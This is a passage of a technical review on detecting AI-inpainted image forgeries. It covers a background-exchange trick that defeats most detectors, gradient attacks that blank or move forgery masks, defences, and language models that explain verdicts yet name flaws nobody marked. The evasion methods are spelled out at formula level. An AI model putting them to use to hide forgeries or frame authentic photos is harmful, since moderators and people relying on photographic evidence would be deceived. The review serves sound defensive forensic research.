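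Developers also train real autoencoders to produce sharp-looking images, which could restore some fine texture, so measurements are better evidence here than the derivation. Nebioglu and colleagues passed real photographs through the autoencoder without editing them. This alone reproduced 97.3% of the change that inpainting causes in the frequency spectrum of the background. Running the diffusion model with the background numbers frozen added 1.6%. In ordinary inpainted images, 43% of the total change in pixel values was outside the mask.

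*Order within Chaos* separately derives the noise loss and adds that the generated region should have even less fine variation than the rebuilt background. Inpainting therefore probably also leaves a local trace, and a detector that responded to it could have a heatmap that was both faithful and useful.

The exchange itself takes one line:

$$x_{\text{ex}}=x\odot(1-M)+\tilde{x}\odot M.$$

The area outside the mask regains its exact original noise and the camera's fixed pattern of slight differences between pixels, which investigators use to match a photograph to a device. The generated content inside the mask still contains the autoencoder artefact.

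Nebioglu and colleagues also prove a limit on detection. Let $D$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the statistics of real and edited images differ. If half the images are real, no detector can have an accuracy above $\tfrac12+\sqrt{D/8}$. $D$ is the sum of a part for the background and a part for the edited region given the background. Exchange sets the background part to zero, so the limit falls unless the other part grows enough to make up for it. The proof adds little to the experiments, because the limit is above 100% once $D$ exceeds 2, and a lower limit does not mean that any particular detector will do worse.

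### Accuracy before and after the exchange

The benchmark has 30,000 matched triplets, each with a real photograph, an inpainted version and an exchanged version. The photographs show faces, streets, indoor rooms and everyday scenes, and the edits come from three latent-diffusion tools. About half of the edits cover no more than 5% of the image. All the images went through the same JPEG saving process, which removes differences in file format. Kuturin and colleagues found with marketplace photographs that such differences can act as a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the label in the data but is not what the detector is meant to find.

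Corvi2023 responds to frequency patterns typical of diffusion models. DDA and B-Free use training data designed to remove shortcuts. C2P-CLIP and UnivFD build on CLIP. The table also includes two commercial services, Hive Moderation and Sightengine, which processed 1,000 images each.

| Detector | Accuracy, inpainted → exchanged | Share of edits caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corvi2023 | 0.942 → 0.554 | 89.0% → 11.4% |
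| DDA | 0.976 → 0.584 | 97.9% → 19.5% |
| B-Free | 0.974 → 0.811 | 97.5% → 64.9% |
| Hive Moderation | 0.914 → 0.548 | 83.4% → 10.2% |
| Sightengine | 0.926 → 0.555 | 86.2% → 12.0% |
| C2P-CLIP | 0.696 → 0.562 | 66.0% → 38.1% |
| UnivFD | 0.552 → 0.550 | 15.9% → 15.4% |

Half of the images in each test are real, and most of these detectors still classify nearly all the real ones correctly. An accuracy of 0.55 can therefore mean that the detector misses almost nine in ten edits. People's accuracy also fell somewhat on exchanged images, but much less than the detectors' did.

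Across the study's 16 systems, those that were more accurate on ordinary inpainting lost more accuracy after the exchange (rank correlation 0.95). Nebioglu and colleagues infer that detectors withstand the exchange only to the extent that they already failed on inpainting. Some of this correlation is inevitable, because a detector that starts near 0.5, like UnivFD, has almost no room to fall.

Ordinary image damage has a much smaller effect. After JPEG compression at quality 80, accuracy on inpainted images was 0.803 for Corvi2023, 0.885 for Hive and 0.831 for Sightengine.

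B-Free's 0.811, which seems to make it the exception, is an average over very different cases. B-Free correctly classifies about 98% of real photographs and catches about 96% of large edits, but it catches only 56% of small edits, which cover up to 20% of the image and make up 76% of the benchmark. Edits of 5% or less would probably include a painted-in crack on a vase. The share of these that B-Free caught fell from 95% to 51% between two versions with the same generated pixels, so the size of the edit cannot explain the fall.

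B-Free clearly responds to something inside the edit, although it misses nearly half of the small edits. The 56% is the share of small edits it catches, not its accuracy. A detector that guessed at random and flagged only 2% of real photographs would also catch only 2% of edits. Nebioglu and colleagues are therefore too harsh when they call this result a collapse to chance, similar to that of the commercial services.

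B-Free's training helps to explain this. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) describes training it on real photographs that a Stable Diffusion inpainting model had regenerated, and on images in which the model had replaced an object. B-Free learns the trace that covers the whole frame from the regenerated photographs, and could learn a local trace from the replaced objects.

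### Which part of the image triggers the verdict

An inpainted photograph differs from a real one in its generated content and in its background. An exchanged photograph also has a seam where the two sources meet. To separate the effects of these three factors, Nebioglu and colleagues built images with different combinations of them and recorded how often Corvi2023 classified each combination as fake.

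| Image | Generated content | Autoencoder background | Seam | Fake rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real photograph | no | no | no | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder copy of a real photograph | no | yes | no | 0.91 |
| Real foreground on an inpainted background | no | yes | yes | 0.88 |
| Inpainted | yes | yes | no | 0.89 |
| Exchanged | yes | no | yes | 0.11 |
| RePaint, which works directly on pixels | yes | no | no | 0.10 |

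They give "real" as the correct answer for every row, which is wrong for the three rows with generated content, but the rates are still informative.

The rise from 0.01 to 0.91 shows that Corvi2023 can classify an image as fake without generated content or a seam. Replacing all the generated pixels in an inpainted image with real ones lowers the rate only from 0.89 to 0.88, so the generated content does not explain the high rate. Restoring the background while keeping the generated content lowers the rate to 0.11.

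Corvi2023 still flags images with a real foreground on an inpainted background 88% of the time, even though they also mix two kinds of pixels and have a seam in the same place as exchanged images. This weakens the objection that exchanged images resemble nothing in the detector's training data because they are mixtures. Softening the seam with seven blending methods also made little difference, as accuracy on exchanged images stayed between 0.53 and 0.62.

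The background already pushes the rate to about 0.9, which may hide some effect of the generated content. The exchanged image is better for detecting that effect. Its rate is ten points above that of a real photograph, so something in or around the edit affects the score. This could be the new content or the small area of autoencoder artefact inside the mask. Separating the two would require a photograph in which only the masked region had passed through the autoencoder, with no new content added.

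The evidence for other detectors varies in strength. DDA flagged 94% of autoencoder copies, C2P-CLIP 68%, and SPAI, which models the frequency spectrum of real images, 61%. But the published accuracy and catch rates imply that C2P-CLIP also flags about 27% of untouched real photographs and SPAI about 42%. The autoencoder therefore raises the flagging rate by around 40 percentage points for C2P-CLIP and 20 for SPAI, compared with 90 for Corvi2023.

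The detectors behaved similarly when shown only part of each image. With the background alone, Corvi2023 had an accuracy of 0.949 on inpainted images, slightly higher than with the whole image, and 0.561 after the exchange. With the edited region alone, its accuracy was about 0.75 both before and after the exchange. The edit contains usable evidence, but that evidence has little influence when the rest of the photograph is present. CLIP 10+, a classifier that uses CLIP's features, was far more accurate on the edited region alone (0.875) than on the whole inpainted image (0.658). A moderator might therefore learn something by submitting a crop of the suspicious area, although these tests used the exact outline of the edit, which a moderator would not have.

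The exchange requires the original photograph. When Nebioglu and colleagues instead removed the background's noise and added artificial sensor noise with matching statistics, Corvi2023's accuracy fell only to 0.833. The need for the original protects against someone who edits a degraded copy found online, but a buyer who photographs a vase and then paints in a crack has the original file. The forger may not need to plan the exchange, because Photoshop's Generative Fill and the "Only masked" setting in Automatic1111, a popular interface for Stable Diffusion, already preserve the background. Corvi2023's accuracy on their output was 0.581 and 0.572, respectively.

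Whether the autoencoder artefact counts as a shortcut depends on what the detector is for. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) points out that DDA trains on reconstructions of real images as its fakes, so DDA does what its developers intended when it flags an autoencoder copy. The trace is also reasonable evidence that a generator produced a whole picture, but it is poor evidence about a crack in a vase because it does not depend on whether the crack is real.

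*When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content* (2024) describes how passing a real photograph through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder can make detectors classify it as synthetic while barely changing how it looks. Someone could use this to discredit authentic evidence.

### What a heatmap of such a detector can show

A simple model illustrates the problem for heatmaps. Divide the image into 196 cells and suppose the detector's "fake" logit is

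$$10\,\bar{t}-5,$$

where $\bar{t}$ is the average strength of the autoencoder artefact, from 0 to 1. After ordinary inpainting, $\bar{t}=1$ and the logit is 5, which gives a probability of 0.993. Removing the artefact from any one cell lowers the logit by 0.05, so a faithful heatmap is flat, although rescaling can still turn some cells red.

Restoring the background around an edit that covers eight cells, or 4% of the image, lowers the logit to −4.6 and the probability to 0.01. Only those eight cells still affect the score, so a faithful map for "fake" would mark exactly the edit. But the verdict is now "authentic", so a moderator has little reason to look at the map.

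Nebioglu and colleagues trained four classifiers and measured how well their heatmaps located edits. They used Grad-CAM for the convolutional networks and attention rollout, which combines the weights each layer gives to different parts of the image, for the two transformers. They marked every pixel above 0.5 on the heatmap and measured the marked area's overlap with the true mask (shared area divided by combined area). The table shows results for the classifiers trained on ordinary inpainting.

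| Classifier | Accuracy, inpainted → exchanged | Mean overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.984 → 0.598 | 0.373 → 0.376 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.819 → 0.603 | 0.393 → 0.393 |
| EfficientNet | 0.952 → 0.567 | 0.466 → 0.476 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.973 → 0.557 | 0.451 → 0.463 |

After the exchange, detection fell sharply but the overlap hardly changed. Under the simple model, the overlap should have improved greatly if the heatmaps were faithful and the artefact was the cue. The paper includes example Grad-CAM maps that fit this prediction, with diffuse heat on the inpainted image and concentrated heat on the exchanged one, but the averages suggest that such examples are unusual.

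The maps may follow visible objects, which are the same in both versions and often coincide with the edit. Alternatively, the measure may be too insensitive. The mean edit covers about 14% of the image, and the paper does not specify whether "mean" overlap includes the background as a second class. If it does, a blank map would score 0 for the edit and about 0.86 for the background, an average of 0.43, which is higher than either transformer's score. Resolution is also a problem, since each cell of ResNet-50's 7-by-7 map covers 2% of the image and the median edit covers only 4%.

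Nebioglu and colleagues report no trivial control, meaning a map made without using the detector, such as random noise or a blob at the centre. Without one, an overlap of 0.47 does not show that the map contains any information about the edit. The result is still a warning to anyone who judges forensic heatmaps by overlap, because the score did not reveal that the detector had stopped working.

### Retraining on exchanged images

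One remedy is to train detectors on exchanged images, where the background contains no clues to the edit. This raised accuracy on such images from 0.567 to 0.672 for EfficientNet and from 0.598 to 0.753 for CLIP, but their accuracy on ordinary inpainting fell to 0.676 and 0.688, respectively. Training EfficientNet on an equal mixture of both kinds worked better overall, with an accuracy of 0.888 on inpainted images and 0.681 on exchanged ones. However, its accuracy was only 0.578 on exchanged images from FLUX.1, a newer generator absent from the training data.

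B-Free showed the same pattern. Further training on ordinary inpainting lowered its accuracy on exchanged images from 0.811 to 0.628, which suggests that the extra data strengthened the shortcut. Training on exchanged images raised the share of small edits it detected from 56% to 65% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary inpainting from 0.974 to 0.842.

The heatmaps improved very little. Nebioglu and colleagues report gains of one to two points in overlap, but the two-point figure for EfficientNet compares results on different test images. When both versions of each classifier are tested on the same images, the gains range from 0.4 to 1.3 points. They interpret the gains as a shift towards the edited content. They may be right, but gains this small are weak evidence when the measure has no trivial control.

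They conclude that better detection needs a different architecture, because ten times as much training data adds only 7.5 points. Their experiments support the narrower conclusion that a standard classifier learns poorly about small edits from a single real-or-fake label per image. When they trained EfficientNet on crops of the edited region, it reached 0.887 on other crops, so the local evidence is strong enough to learn from, though some of it may again be autoencoder artefacts.

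### Newer and closed editing tools

The background trace is weaker in newer generators. FLUX.1 compresses each block into 16 numbers instead of four and alters the background less. Corvi2023's accuracy on ordinary inpainting falls accordingly, from 0.951 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.917 for SDXL, a later version, and 0.882 for FLUX.1. After the exchange, accuracy is about 0.55 to 0.57 for all three.

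RePaint, which has no autoencoder and leaves the background untouched, gives 0.548 without any exchange. Nebioglu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between background change and accuracy. This is weak evidence because there are only four tools and RePaint is far from the other three, though the order is what their explanation predicts. RePaint is not very practical for forgers because it takes about nine minutes for a 256-by-256 image on an older graphics card and usually needs separate training for each kind of picture.

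Across images, the autoencoder's error correlated with the change caused by inpainting at 0.60 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but at only 0.16 for SDXL and FLUX.1. The exchange still defeats detection for the two newer models, so the background clearly matters, but the autoencoder may explain less of the change than it does in the older model.

Closed commercial editors that redraw the whole picture are untested because they do not provide a mask. Nebioglu and colleagues expect them to show the problem even more strongly. A forger could still draw a mask by hand and paste the edited region into the original, but this would be harder if the editor had also shifted or recoloured the rest of the scene.

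### Tests by other researchers

*TGIF* (2024) had already reported a contrast between "fully regenerated" inpainted images, where the tool has redrawn everything, and "spliced" ones, where only the edit is new. It reports that whole-image detectors may flag regenerated images but cannot locate the edit, while traditional localisers, which produce forgery masks, find the edit in spliced images but fail on regenerated ones.

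Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*, tested detectors trained on fully synthetic images. On regenerated images from the *TGIF* collection, their best detector had an AUROC of 0.96 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.92 for SDXL. When they included spliced images, the AUROC fell to 0.69. All their detectors performed close to chance on edits smaller than 5% of the image. They attribute this to the detectors' reliance on traces that cover the whole frame.

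Another of their results seems to contradict this. Across all their data, the same detector did better on what they class as masked inpainting (0.71) than on full regeneration (0.60). But edits from the main masked-inpainting tools covered 56% of the image on average, while those from Adobe Firefly and FLUX.1, which they class as regeneration, covered 5.5%. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the background from the effects of edit size and generator quality.

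Not every detector responds to the autoencoder artefact. In Pandey's tests, classifiers trained on generated images flagged only 15–25% of autoencoder copies of real photographs, while classifiers trained on such copies, using the middle layers of the same underlying network, flagged 98%. The artefact is also specific to a particular decoder. A score based on a generator's exact decoder caught 94–100% of its images at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 7–42% for nearly identical versions of that decoder. The performance of Pandey's trained detectors fell by 19 to 27 points after a single resize followed by JPEG saving, or after a mild blur.

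*Simplicity Prevails* (2026) also finds that detectors built on general-purpose vision models hardly respond to autoencoder copies, while DDA does. Even without that shortcut, these detectors struggle with local edits, because they condense the whole image into one set of features, where the untouched regions probably outweigh the edit.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 generated or edited images that had circulated online. B-Free caught 36% of them and DDA 38%. For 20 edits, the collection also includes the original photograph. On 17 of these pairs, most of the 24 systems tested accepted both versions as authentic. In one case, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. No system separated this edit from the original. The study does not identify the cause of these failures. Sharing an image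 online weakens many forensic traces, and the edits were made with various tools, some of them unknown.

Restoring the background can also help a defender, because it creates a contrast between the edit and its surroundings. In *TGIF2*, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested CAT-Net, a localiser that detects inconsistent compression traces. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed pixels and false alarms, was 0.89 on spliced images and 0.02 on regenerated ones. The 0.89 may not be typical, since Doi, Itier and colleagues (2025), in *DinoLizer*, measured only 0.23 for CAT-Net on spliced images from the original *TGIF*. Because CAT-Net depends on compression traces, differences in how the two teams saved or resized the files could explain the gap, but neither paper examines this. TruFor, another localiser, scored about 0.8 on spliced images in both studies.

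Most localisers learn two classes, real and inpainted, so when a tool has regenerated the background, the autoencoder artefact appears in both classes during training. To address this, Doi and colleagues added a third class for areas that had passed through the autoencoder without gaining new content. This raised the average overlap with the true edit from 0.51 to 0.55. On their own test set, their localiser still did better with original backgrounds (0.66) than with regenerated ones (0.45).

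Localisers can learn shortcuts from their training data. Mareen and colleagues trained TruFor on regenerated images in which the edit always replaced an object. In one test photograph, the edit covered a random rectangle and changed a sign in the background, but the localiser marked an unedited tennis racket. Adding randomly placed edits to the training data reduced this bias towards objects without making the localiser worse at finding replaced objects.

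## Forgery masks and written explanations as replacements for heatmaps

Some researchers want to replace heatmaps rather than repair them. They train a model to produce the explanation itself, as a forgery mask or written text. Developers can then score that explanation against a known answer, such as the true outline of an edit or a list of flaws that people found in the picture. Training does not correct heatmaps in this way. When Nebioglu and colleagues retrained classifiers on images with genuine backgrounds, the heatmaps located edits barely better than before.

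The model still computes its explanation from pixels that an attacker controls. In one respect, a mask is easier to attack than a gradient heatmap, because changing it requires only the ordinary gradient of the model's output. Attackers had to replace the network's ReLUs with smoother activation functions to change a gradient heatmap.

### How an attacker blanks or moves a mask

A localiser gives each pixel $i$ a probability $P_i$ of having been edited. During training, developers compare $P_i$ with the true mask $M_i$, which is 1 for edited pixels and 0 elsewhere, and adjust the model to reduce the error. Many also reward overlap with the edit, because a blank mask gets 95% of the pixels right when the edit covers 5% of the image.

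An attacker can run this process in reverse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step that increases the training error $\mathcal{L}$:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\big(P(x),M\big).$$

The resulting mask is usually scrambled. It misses parts of the edit and marks genuine areas. The Carlini–Wagner attack aims for a blank mask instead. In simplified form, it looks for the noise $\delta$ that minimises

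$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+2\sum_i\big(P_i(x+\delta)-t\big),$$

where $t$ is the threshold above which the software marks a pixel as forged. The first term keeps the noise faint, and the second pushes every probability down. An attacker who wanted to move the mask could use another shape as the target.

In *Active Adversarial Noise Suppression for Image Forgery Localization* (2025), Peng, Tan and colleagues tested six attacks on four localisers, with full access to each localiser's weights. The table gives F1 scores for PGD, the multi-step attack, on IMD20, a set of 2,010 forged images based on photographs collected online. The attacks changed each pixel by at most one to three brightness levels, and the scores are averages over those strengths.

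| Localiser | No attack | Attacked | Attacked, with defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IF-OSN | 0.488 | 0.087 | 0.443 |
| MVSS-Net | 0.245 | 0.039 | 0.245 |
| HDF-Net | 0.341 | 0.104 | 0.308 |
| CoDE | 0.742 | 0.025 | 0.701 |

CoDE, the most accurate of the four, lost almost all of its score. On another dataset, Columbia, the six attacks reduced its score from 0.881 to between 0.005 and 0.132. The drop was smaller in some cases. On MISD, a set of 227 composite images, IF-OSN kept about half its usual score under PGD.

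Attacks on localisers predate these models. Fang and Stamm (2022), in *Attacking Image Splicing Detection and Localization Algorithms Using Synthetic Traces*, targeted tools that compare patches of a photograph to find ones that seem to come from a different camera. They trained a generator to rewrite the faint camera traces across the whole image so that every patch seemed to match. On DSO-1, a set of realistic composites, the attack reduced the F1 score of one tool, Forensic Similarity Graph, from 0.84 to 0.40, and that of another, Noiseprint, from 0.75 to 0.47, although the generator had not been trained against Noiseprint.

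They also used the generator to make genuine content look forged. After they changed the traces on one woman in an authentic group photograph, all three tools they tried marked her as pasted in. This is only one example, but it shows that an attacker can target a chosen part of a real picture as well as hide a forgery.

### Cancelling the attacker's noise

Peng and colleagues leave the localiser unchanged and defend it with a second network, which adds faint noise to every incoming image to cancel the attacker's. They trained the second network first to restore the localiser's internal features and then to restore its mask. Under the one-step attack, CoDE recovered 91.1% of its usual score when they trained the second network to restore features, but only 50.6% when they trained it to restore the original pixels.

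The complete defence recovered most of the lost accuracy, including under attacks not used in its training. On unattacked images, the four localisers kept between 94.3% and 99.3% of their usual scores on average. Ordinary processing, such as JPEG compression, resizing, added noise and median filtering, was much less useful. It made almost no difference to the one-step attack and only partly reversed the Carlini–Wagner attack.

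Some of the recovered scores are suspiciously high. On the CASIAv1 dataset, CoDE scored 0.723 without an attack but 0.783 after the one-step attack and the defence. This is possibly because the attack computes its noise from the true mask, so the noise may reveal where the edit is, and the defence was trained on exactly this kind of noise. The defended score was 0.680 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which does not use the true mask. A forger has no reason to leave such a clue, so this lower score is probably a better guide to how the defence would perform against real forgeries.

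Peng and colleagues also call their tests of the defence white-box, but they computed the adversarial noise against the localiser alone, without accounting for the defence. An attacker with access to both networks could compute the noise using gradients through both, as Pinhasov and colleagues did when they defeated their own heatmap-based attack detector.

### Attacks that carry over from a shared encoder

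It is difficult for a platform to protect its localiser by keeping the weights secret when the localiser builds on a public model. *ForensicsSAM* (Peng, Tan and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, examines localisers based on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a public model that outlines objects in photographs. SAM's encoder turns an image into features, and its decoder turns the features into outlines. Developers adapt SAM to forensics by retraining the decoder or adding small trainable parts to the encoder, because retraining the whole model takes a lot of computation.

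The attacker needs only the public encoder $E$. The attack looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\;d\big(E(x+\delta),E(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon,$$

which means noise that changes the features as much as possible while remaining faint. It uses neither the finished localiser nor its training data.

FakeShield, one of the targets, uses SAM's published encoder unchanged, so its decoder receives the damaged features directly. Other localisers modify the encoder, but often only slightly. In a common method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a layer that computed $Wx$ now computes $Wx+BAx$, where $W$ stays frozen and the developer trains only the two small matrices $A$ and $B$. Noise that reaches this layer as $\delta$ shifts its output by $W\delta+BA\delta$. The attacker has already made $W\delta$ harmful, and ordinary forensic training does not optimise $A$ and $B$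 to make $BA\delta$ cancel it.

The table gives average F1 scores over ten test sets. The attacked scores cover four attacks, each at two strengths, with changes of up to 8 or 12 brightness levels.

| Localiser | No attack | Attacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoSAM | 0.626 | 0.244–0.260 |
| SAFIRE | 0.572 | 0.316–0.390 |
| FakeShield | 0.587 | 0.260–0.284 |
| ForensicsSAM | 0.753 | 0.630–0.660 |

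The attacked masks from AutoSAM and FakeShield score around 0.25, but they may contain almost no information. Peng and colleagues use a "permuted" F1, which normally means scoring both the mask and its inverse and keeping the better result. The inverse of a blank mask marks the whole image, so when the edit covers a share $p$ of the image, a blank mask scores $2p/(1+p)$. For an edit covering 14% of the image, that is about 0.25.

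ForensicsSAM resists the attacks because it first checks for them with a small classifier, which estimates how likely the image is to contain adversarial noise. If the estimate exceeds 0.5, the system switches on extra layers that Peng and colleagues trained to return the features to their normal values. Without these layers, ForensicsSAM's score under attack falls to 0.246, no better than AutoSAM's.

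An attacker would therefore aim to keep the small classifier's estimate below 0.5. The classifier recognised almost every attacked image in the tests, even when Peng and colleagues added noise designed to mislead it. But they made that noise using the public model from which they had trained the classifier, not the finished classifier. They also trained the classifier on noise as faint as 2 brightness levels, but tested it only at 8 and 12, where the noise is easier to recognise.

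Recompressing images during upload would not solve the problem. JPEG compression at quality 75 raised FakeShield's score under one attack from 0.284 to 0.379, still far below 0.587. Blurring helped AutoSAM and FakeShield more but did not help SAFIRE, and it can also damage the traces that localisers need in unattacked images.

Even without an attacker, these masks are weak evidence in some of the cases that matter to a marketplace. On CocoGlide, whose forgeries all come from inpainting, ForensicsSAM distinguished real from forged images with an accuracy of 0.585, where guessing would give 0.5. Localisers also tend to mark stray pixels in genuine photographs, which causes false accusations if the software treats any marked area as proof of forgery. ForensicsSAM avoids some of these errors by computing the verdict separately from the mask, but the mask therefore does not strictly explain the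 verdict. Although both come from the same features, a moderator could see a correct mask beside a wrong verdict.

### Training against ordinary edits

Fatima and colleagues consider a broader range of attacks. Their detector, from December 2025, has one part that classifies the image and another that maps suspicious areas. They call the map a heatmap, but they train the network to match target masks, so it is closer to a forgery mask.

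During training, the software applies three randomly chosen edits to each image and keeps whichever causes the largest error. The edits come from six families:

- JPEG recompression
- slight warping
- removing noise and adding artificial grain
- smoothing along seams
- small changes in brightness or colour
- re-encoding like that of a social app

A forger could easily make any of these edits, but none relies on the detector's gradients or on querying its scores. The tests used the same six families, so they do not measure resistance to an attacker who optimises against this detector. Fatima and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no guarantee against attackers who adapt.

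The test set had 240 images, 118 real and 122 fake. The detector ranked every fake above every real image, with or without the edits. With one threshold for all conditions, it made at most two errors in any condition. The sample is small, however, so even with no misses among 122 fakes, the true miss rate could be as high as about 2.4% at 95% confidence.

The evidence for the maps is much weaker. Fatima and colleagues had no records of which pixels were edited, so they used a blurred box around the face as the target for both training and evaluating the maps. The training procedure, as printed, applies this target to real photographs as well as fakes. A program that only found faces could therefore score well even if it could not detect forgery.

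The paper says that the maps concentrate inside the face region before and after the edits, but gives no figures for this. It also reports that strict overlap with the face boxes was close to zero and attributes this to the coarse targets. That explanation is unconvincing, because the network learned from the same coarse targets and could have matched them. The example pictures show fainter maps on real faces than on fake ones, which is encouraging, but they were chosen for display.

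The way the system combines maps could also help an attacker. The system makes three slightly altered copies of each image, averages their scores, and keeps the highest map value at every pixel. Keeping the highest value makes a real hot spot harder to erase, but it should also make a false one easier to add, since the attacker has to succeed on only one copy.

### Verdicts in words

A forgery mask marks a region of an image but doesn't show what is wrong with it. Multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, can describe the flaw in words, for example that a shadow falls the wrong way or that a crack has unnaturally smooth edges. A moderator could copy such a description directly into a reply to an appeal.

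*EviDet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two designs. In the first, used by SIDA and FakeShield, one model produces both the verdict and the explanation. In the second, a separate detector examines the image and passes clues to a language model, which writes the explanation. The clues may be a mask, an attention map or short descriptions of suspicious features.

Either design can produce text that has little to do with the verdict. Developers usually train the language model on reference explanations, so it learns how forensic reports sound and can write "inconsistent lighting" about a photograph whose lighting is consistent. It can also mention a real flaw that had no effect on the verdict. If the detector flagged the vase photograph because of the autoencoder artefact, a sentence about the crack's smooth edges would be plausible but unfaithful, even if the edges were smooth.

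EviDet follows the second design but trains the detector to use the same evidence map that it passes to the language model. The map gives each of 1,024 patches a score $e_i$ from 0 to 1. The detector combines the patches' features $f_i$ into a weighted average and classifies the result:

$$F=\frac{\sum_i(1+e_i)f_i}{\sum_i(1+e_i)}.$$

This formula alone does not make the map faithful, because a patch with a score of 0 still has half the weight of a patch with a score of 1. If 50 patches scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the marked patches would have only about 9% of the total weight. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a training loss that requires the "fake" verdict to hold when mainly the marked patches' features are kept and to weaken when those features are suppressed.

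They then tested this on the finished detector. Deleting the patches ranked highest by the evidence map lowered the probability of "fake" by 0.788 on average, compared with 0.176 for the same number of patches chosen by Grad-CAM. Keeping only the top patches lowered the probability by 0.065 with the evidence map and 0.263 with Grad-CAM. Keeping randomly chosen patches lowered it by 0.062, about the same as with the map, so most of the evidence for the map comes from the deletion test.

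The comparison puts Grad-CAM at a disadvantage, because Zhang and colleagues had trained the detector to depend on the evidence map in almost exactly the way the comparison tests. It does show that the map is faithful to how this detector uses its features. The map is a less reliable guide to which parts of the photograph mattered, because each patch's features can include information from the whole image.

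### Invented flaws

The language model receives the detector's features, its verdict and the evidence map. To make the text depend on the map, EviDet computes the probability of each possible next word twice, once with the map and once with a blank map. It then ranks the likeliest words by

$$s(v)=2\log p_{\text{map}}(v)-\log p_{\text{blank}}(v).$$

Suppose "lighting" has a probability of 0.30 with or without the map, while "outline" has 0.20 with it and 0.05 without it. Ranking by $s$ is the same as ranking by $p_{\text{map}}^2/p_{\text{blank}}$, which gives 0.30 for "lighting" and 0.80 for "outline". The system therefore chooses "outline", although "lighting" is more probable in both cases.

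*TriDF* (2025), a benchmark for such explanations, covers 16 kinds of manipulation in three media. It tests whether a model notices flaws, reaches the right verdict and avoids inventing evidence. People marked the flaws in each example, and the benchmark compares the model's text with their notes. Zhang and colleagues used its images to test several systems that had not trained on them.

| System | Named flaws that people did not mark | Explanations with at least one such flaw | Marked flaws that the text mentions |
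| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.7% | 99.9% | 25.6% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 65.4% | 87.4% | 22.8% |
| FakeShield | 97.5% | 99.7% | 2.5% |
| SIDA-7B | 85.6% | 99.0% | 9.0% |
| EviDet, ordinary word choice | 72.6% | 93.3% | 24.7% |
| EviDet, map-based word choice | 54.0% | 84.0% | 38.5% |

Choosing words with the map reduces the share of named flaws that the annotations don't support from 72.6% to 54.0%, and the text also mentions more of the flaws that people marked. But 84% of EviDet's explanations still include at least one unsupported flaw, so a moderator could not safely copy such text into a reply without checking each statement against the picture.

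The two specialised forensic systems, SIDA and FakeShield, did worse than the general-purpose models Qwen3-VL and MiMo-VL on the first measure. Evidently, a system can write in the style of a forensic report without describing the particular image well. On another dataset, SIDA's explanations scored 41.0 out of 100 for similarity to the wording of reference texts, and EviDet's scored 42.1. A developer who measured only this similarity would see little difference between the two systems.

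TriDF's measures assess plausibility, since they compare the text with what people noticed. A detector may rely on a real trace that nobody can see, and these measures would count an accurate description of it as invented. A text could also list every flaw that people marked and still omit the reason for the verdict. The deletion test measures faithfulness, but only for EviDet's map. A direct test of the text would remove the regions or features it mentions and check whether the verdict changes.

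The language model also receives the verdict before it starts writing, so if the detector is wrong, the model has to justify the error. This would happen often on unfamiliar images, since EviDet's accuracy was 99.4% on the dataset it trained on but only 70.5% on TriDF. Zhang and colleagues warn that a convincing explanation can make a wrong verdict harder to notice.

### Whether an attacker can change the text

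An explanation could be faithful to every image and still change when an attacker adds noise, so accuracy on ordinary images cannot show whether the text is robust. Neither EviDet nor ForensicsSAM measures the text's robustness directly. Zhang and colleagues tested EviDet with JPEG compression, blur, noise and resizing, none of which is an optimised attack. Its F1 score for classification was still 93.8% at JPEG quality 50, but that score measures the verdict, not the explanation. In *ForensicsSAM*, Peng and colleagues attacked FakeShield, which writes explanations, but scored only its masks.

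FakeShield's text might have survived that attack, because a different model, LLaVA, writes it. A moderator could then see a blank mask beside a sentence describing the edit, and a careful one might notice the contradiction. An attacker could try to prevent this by targeting both models. LLaVA takes in images through a version of CLIP, and X-Shift can already move CLIP's heatmaps, but that doesn't show it could change LLaVA's text.

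EviDet may be exposed in a similar way, because it adapts DINOv3, another public image encoder, with the same low-rank method that left SAM-based localisers vulnerable. Noise made using DINOv3 alone might therefore disturb the evidence map, and the text would probably change too, since Zhang and colleagues designed it to follow the map. An attacker could find it harder to preserve the "fake" verdict, because they also trained the verdict to depend on the marked patches. An experiment would need to record the verdict, map and text before and after the attack, and check whether the new text places the forgery in a part of the image that nobody edited.

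## Whether heatmaps show what changes the detector's score

An attack on a heatmap does the most harm when the map had accurately shown what the detector relied on, because an inaccurate map can mislead a moderator without any attacker. Defenders and critics of heatmaps therefore disagree first about unattacked images, particularly about whether the regions a map marks affect the detector's score more than other regions do.

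### Sanity checks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) was an early test of whether heatmaps depend on a network's training. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map each time. They also compared maps from properly trained networks with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a good deal in both tests.

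Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, in which layers of the network were given random weights. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, however many layers were randomized. With integrated gradients, the signs of the values became unrelated to those in the original map almost at once, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several layers had been randomized. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps.

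*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that whether a method passes the weight test depends on the data. On the tasks constructed for that paper, guided backpropagation passed too. Even a method that always marked the least important part of the image would pass, because its maps would change with the weights.

### Removing regions and measuring the score

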